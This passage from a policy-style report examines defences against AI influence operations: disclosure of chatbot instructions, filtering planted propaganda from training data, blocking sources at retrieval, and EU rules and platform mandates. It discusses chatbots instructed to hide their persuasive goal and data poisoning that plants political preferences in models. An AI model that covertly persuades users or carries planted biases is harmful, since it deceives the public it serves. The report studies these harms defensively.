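The ordinary label probably failed because it told people nothing new. Even without it, 98–99% of participants knew they were talking to an AI. That explanation does not apply to social media, where readers often cannot tell who wrote a post. But in the study by Gallegos and colleagues, the label failed with written messages too.

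In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, disclosing a chatbot's instructions halved its persuasive effect, which makes disclosure the best-supported defence against persuasive chatbots. The experiment did not test the parts of the disclosure separately, so people may have reacted mainly to the chatbot's instruction to hide its goal. Participants also had to exchange messages with the chatbot at least twice, whereas outside a study some people would read the notice and leave. The effect of disclosure might weaken as people get used to such notices.

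A covert operator would never publish its instructions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr accept that the method depends on what the organisation behind the chatbot reports, so they argue for binding, auditable disclosures. These could work for registered campaigns and large AI companies, including a company tempted to add a hidden political instruction to its assistant. They would also burden organisations that use persuasive AI honestly. Participants who saw the instructions judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for the campaign, and a health ministry's vaccination chatbot might meet the same reaction.

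### Keeping planted text out of chatbots

Developers can search their data for planted text before they train on it, and anyone can search a public archive, as DFRLab did with Common Crawl. But an audit finds only what the auditor thinks to look for, and finding a page does not show that it changed a model. Post-training offers some accidental protection, since it removed most of the planted preference in small models.

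The Latvian company Tilde went further and deliberately removed propaganda from the training data for *TildeOpen LLM*, its model for 34 European languages. It began with lists of banned web domains, including one from Latvia's media regulator. The remaining Russian text contained a lot of anti-Ukrainian material, so the company used software to sort the Russian documents into 200 groups by which words occurred together. It then deleted every group whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

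The second filter can catch propaganda that other websites have copied, which a list of domains misses. But it selects by topic, not by truth or origin, so it also deletes independent Russian journalism about the war and Russian-language writing in support of gay rights. With less honest material left on those topics, any false page that gets through has less competition, so the filter may create the kind of data void that an operator needs. The paper's main benchmarks cover grammar, reading comprehension and exam questions, so good scores on them don't show whether the model repeats less propaganda.

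Blocking a source at retrieval is quicker and easier to reverse than removing it from training data. A company can remove a site from its chatbot's search results in a day, without retraining the model. But the chatbot may find the same claims on other sites, as happened after some chatbots stopped citing the Pravda network.

Publishing reliable material works even against sources that nobody has identified yet. If Ostrey's council puts its monthly test results on a plain web page that crawlers can read, a chatbot can find those results instead of only the rumour. Publishing them requires no judgement about anyone else's speech, and it also helps residents who never use a chatbot. But nobody can publish material in advance about a person or event that an operator has yet to invent. Someone has to publish a denial quickly, and checking a story usually takes longer than making it up.

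The work also needs funding. *Safeguarding access to reliable information in the age of AI*, Şimşek's background paper for the Forum on Information and Democracy, reports that people are nearly twice as likely to follow links to sources when Google shows no AI summary. It also cites a forecast that visits to publishers from search engines will fall by more than 40% within three years. Publishers that lose those visits have less money for reporting and more reason to block AI crawlers, so government-funded outlets make up a larger share of the material that AI systems can collect.

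### Who decides what counts as propaganda

TildeOpen's developers relied partly on a national regulator's list. Other developers use lists from a company such as NewsGuard, or make their own. A regulator has legal authority and usually has to follow a procedure. But a list that seems reasonable in Latvia may not seem reasonable elsewhere, and another government could use the same power to ban its critics. A company can act faster, but outsiders may never learn what it removed.

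Ownership is a poor test by itself because state media also publish plenty of ordinary news. *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, is a straightforward report on European regulation. A filter against state media would remove it along with the party's slogans. Judging each claim would be fairer, but nobody can do that by hand for billions of pages. Schroeder and colleagues prefer to judge behaviour, although they note that professional fact-checkers are accurate and agree well with one another.

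The same approach could work for training data. A developer could exclude sites that hide their owners or copy nearly everything they publish, whatever their politics. That would exclude the Pravda network without requiring the developer to judge claims about Ukraine. It would not exclude openly owned state broadcasters. If a developer decided to exclude those too, it could at least publish the list of excluded sites and let their owners appeal.

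### Laws and company policies

The EU has the most extensive rules. Article 5 of its AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. That threshold is high, and a regulator would struggle to prove significant harm from a chatbot that shifted opinions on basic income by 1 percentage point. According to Xinhua, the European Commission announced that enforcement of the Act's bans would begin on 2 August 2026.

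Article 50, which took effect on the same day, requires companies to tell chatbot users that they are dealing with an AI, and to mark synthetic content so that software can recognise it. More than 180 organisations have signed a voluntary code on how to comply. Paraphrasing or translating a text can remove its marks. Publishers must also label certain AI-written texts on matters of public interest, but Şimşek notes an exception for text that has had human review and editorial control. An operator could try to claim this exception by having somebody skim each article.

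The AI Act's duties for makers of general-purpose models may be more useful than the labels it requires. These makers must publish summaries of their training data, which could help outside auditors, and those with the most advanced models must address the risk of harmful manipulation. The EU has postponed the rules for certain high-risk systems until December 2027, but it has not postponed these duties.

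The Digital Services Act covers distribution. Platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU must assess the risks their services pose to elections and public debate. According to Şimşek, it is still unclear whether chatbots such as ChatGPT count as either. They search the web like a search engine but write the answer themselves, and the Act's drafters did not plan for that combination.

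Anthropic and OpenAI ban users whom they catch running covert campaigns, and their models refuse some requests for help. These company rules are the only defence that can stop a campaign before it publishes anything, but they do not affect operators who run their own models. The public also has to trust AI companies to apply the rules evenly, including to customers and governments they would rather not offend.

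Schroeder and colleagues propose an AI Influence Observatory to pool this scattered evidence. It would be a network of universities, non-profit groups and international bodies that agree on standards of proof, give approved researchers access to data and publish verified reports of incidents. Regulators could act on these reports, but the observatory itself would not punish anyone. It could make the companies' claims about reach easier to check, though it would still depend on those companies for data. Its reports could also feed the distrust that some operators want to create.

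### The case for and against mandates

Schroeder and colleagues doubt that voluntary measures will be enough. Fake accounts inflate the activity figures that platforms earn money from, so removing the accounts can reduce a platform's revenue. Users cannot punish a platform for hosting fake accounts they do not recognise. A legal duty would also stop careful platforms from losing business to careless ones.

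They also warn that a government could use a badly designed mandate to punish platforms that host its opponents, and that domestic politicians are among the most prolific sources of manipulation. Rules written for large companies could also make it impossible to run a small or decentralised network. If the law fines platforms for every bot they miss but not for every person they ban by mistake, they will ban too many people, and *TeleTwin* suggests that some political communities would suffer much more than others.

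Some lawyers and philosophers would go beyond platform rules. Şimşek discusses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's argument that passing off a machine as a person should be a crime, like counterfeiting money, because it damages the trust society depends on. A general ban would catch satire and fiction, so Şimşek thinks only a narrow offence is defensible, such as using fake people with intent to defraud or to interfere with an election.

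Schroeder and colleagues suggest enforcing any mandate financially, for example by excluding non-compliant platforms from advertising markets or app stores. Large companies would take this seriously, but it would also give a few app stores and advertising firms power over political speech. They also propose a duty to publish independently audited figures on fake accounts, which is harder to abuse because it gives officials no say over which accounts or posts a platform removes.
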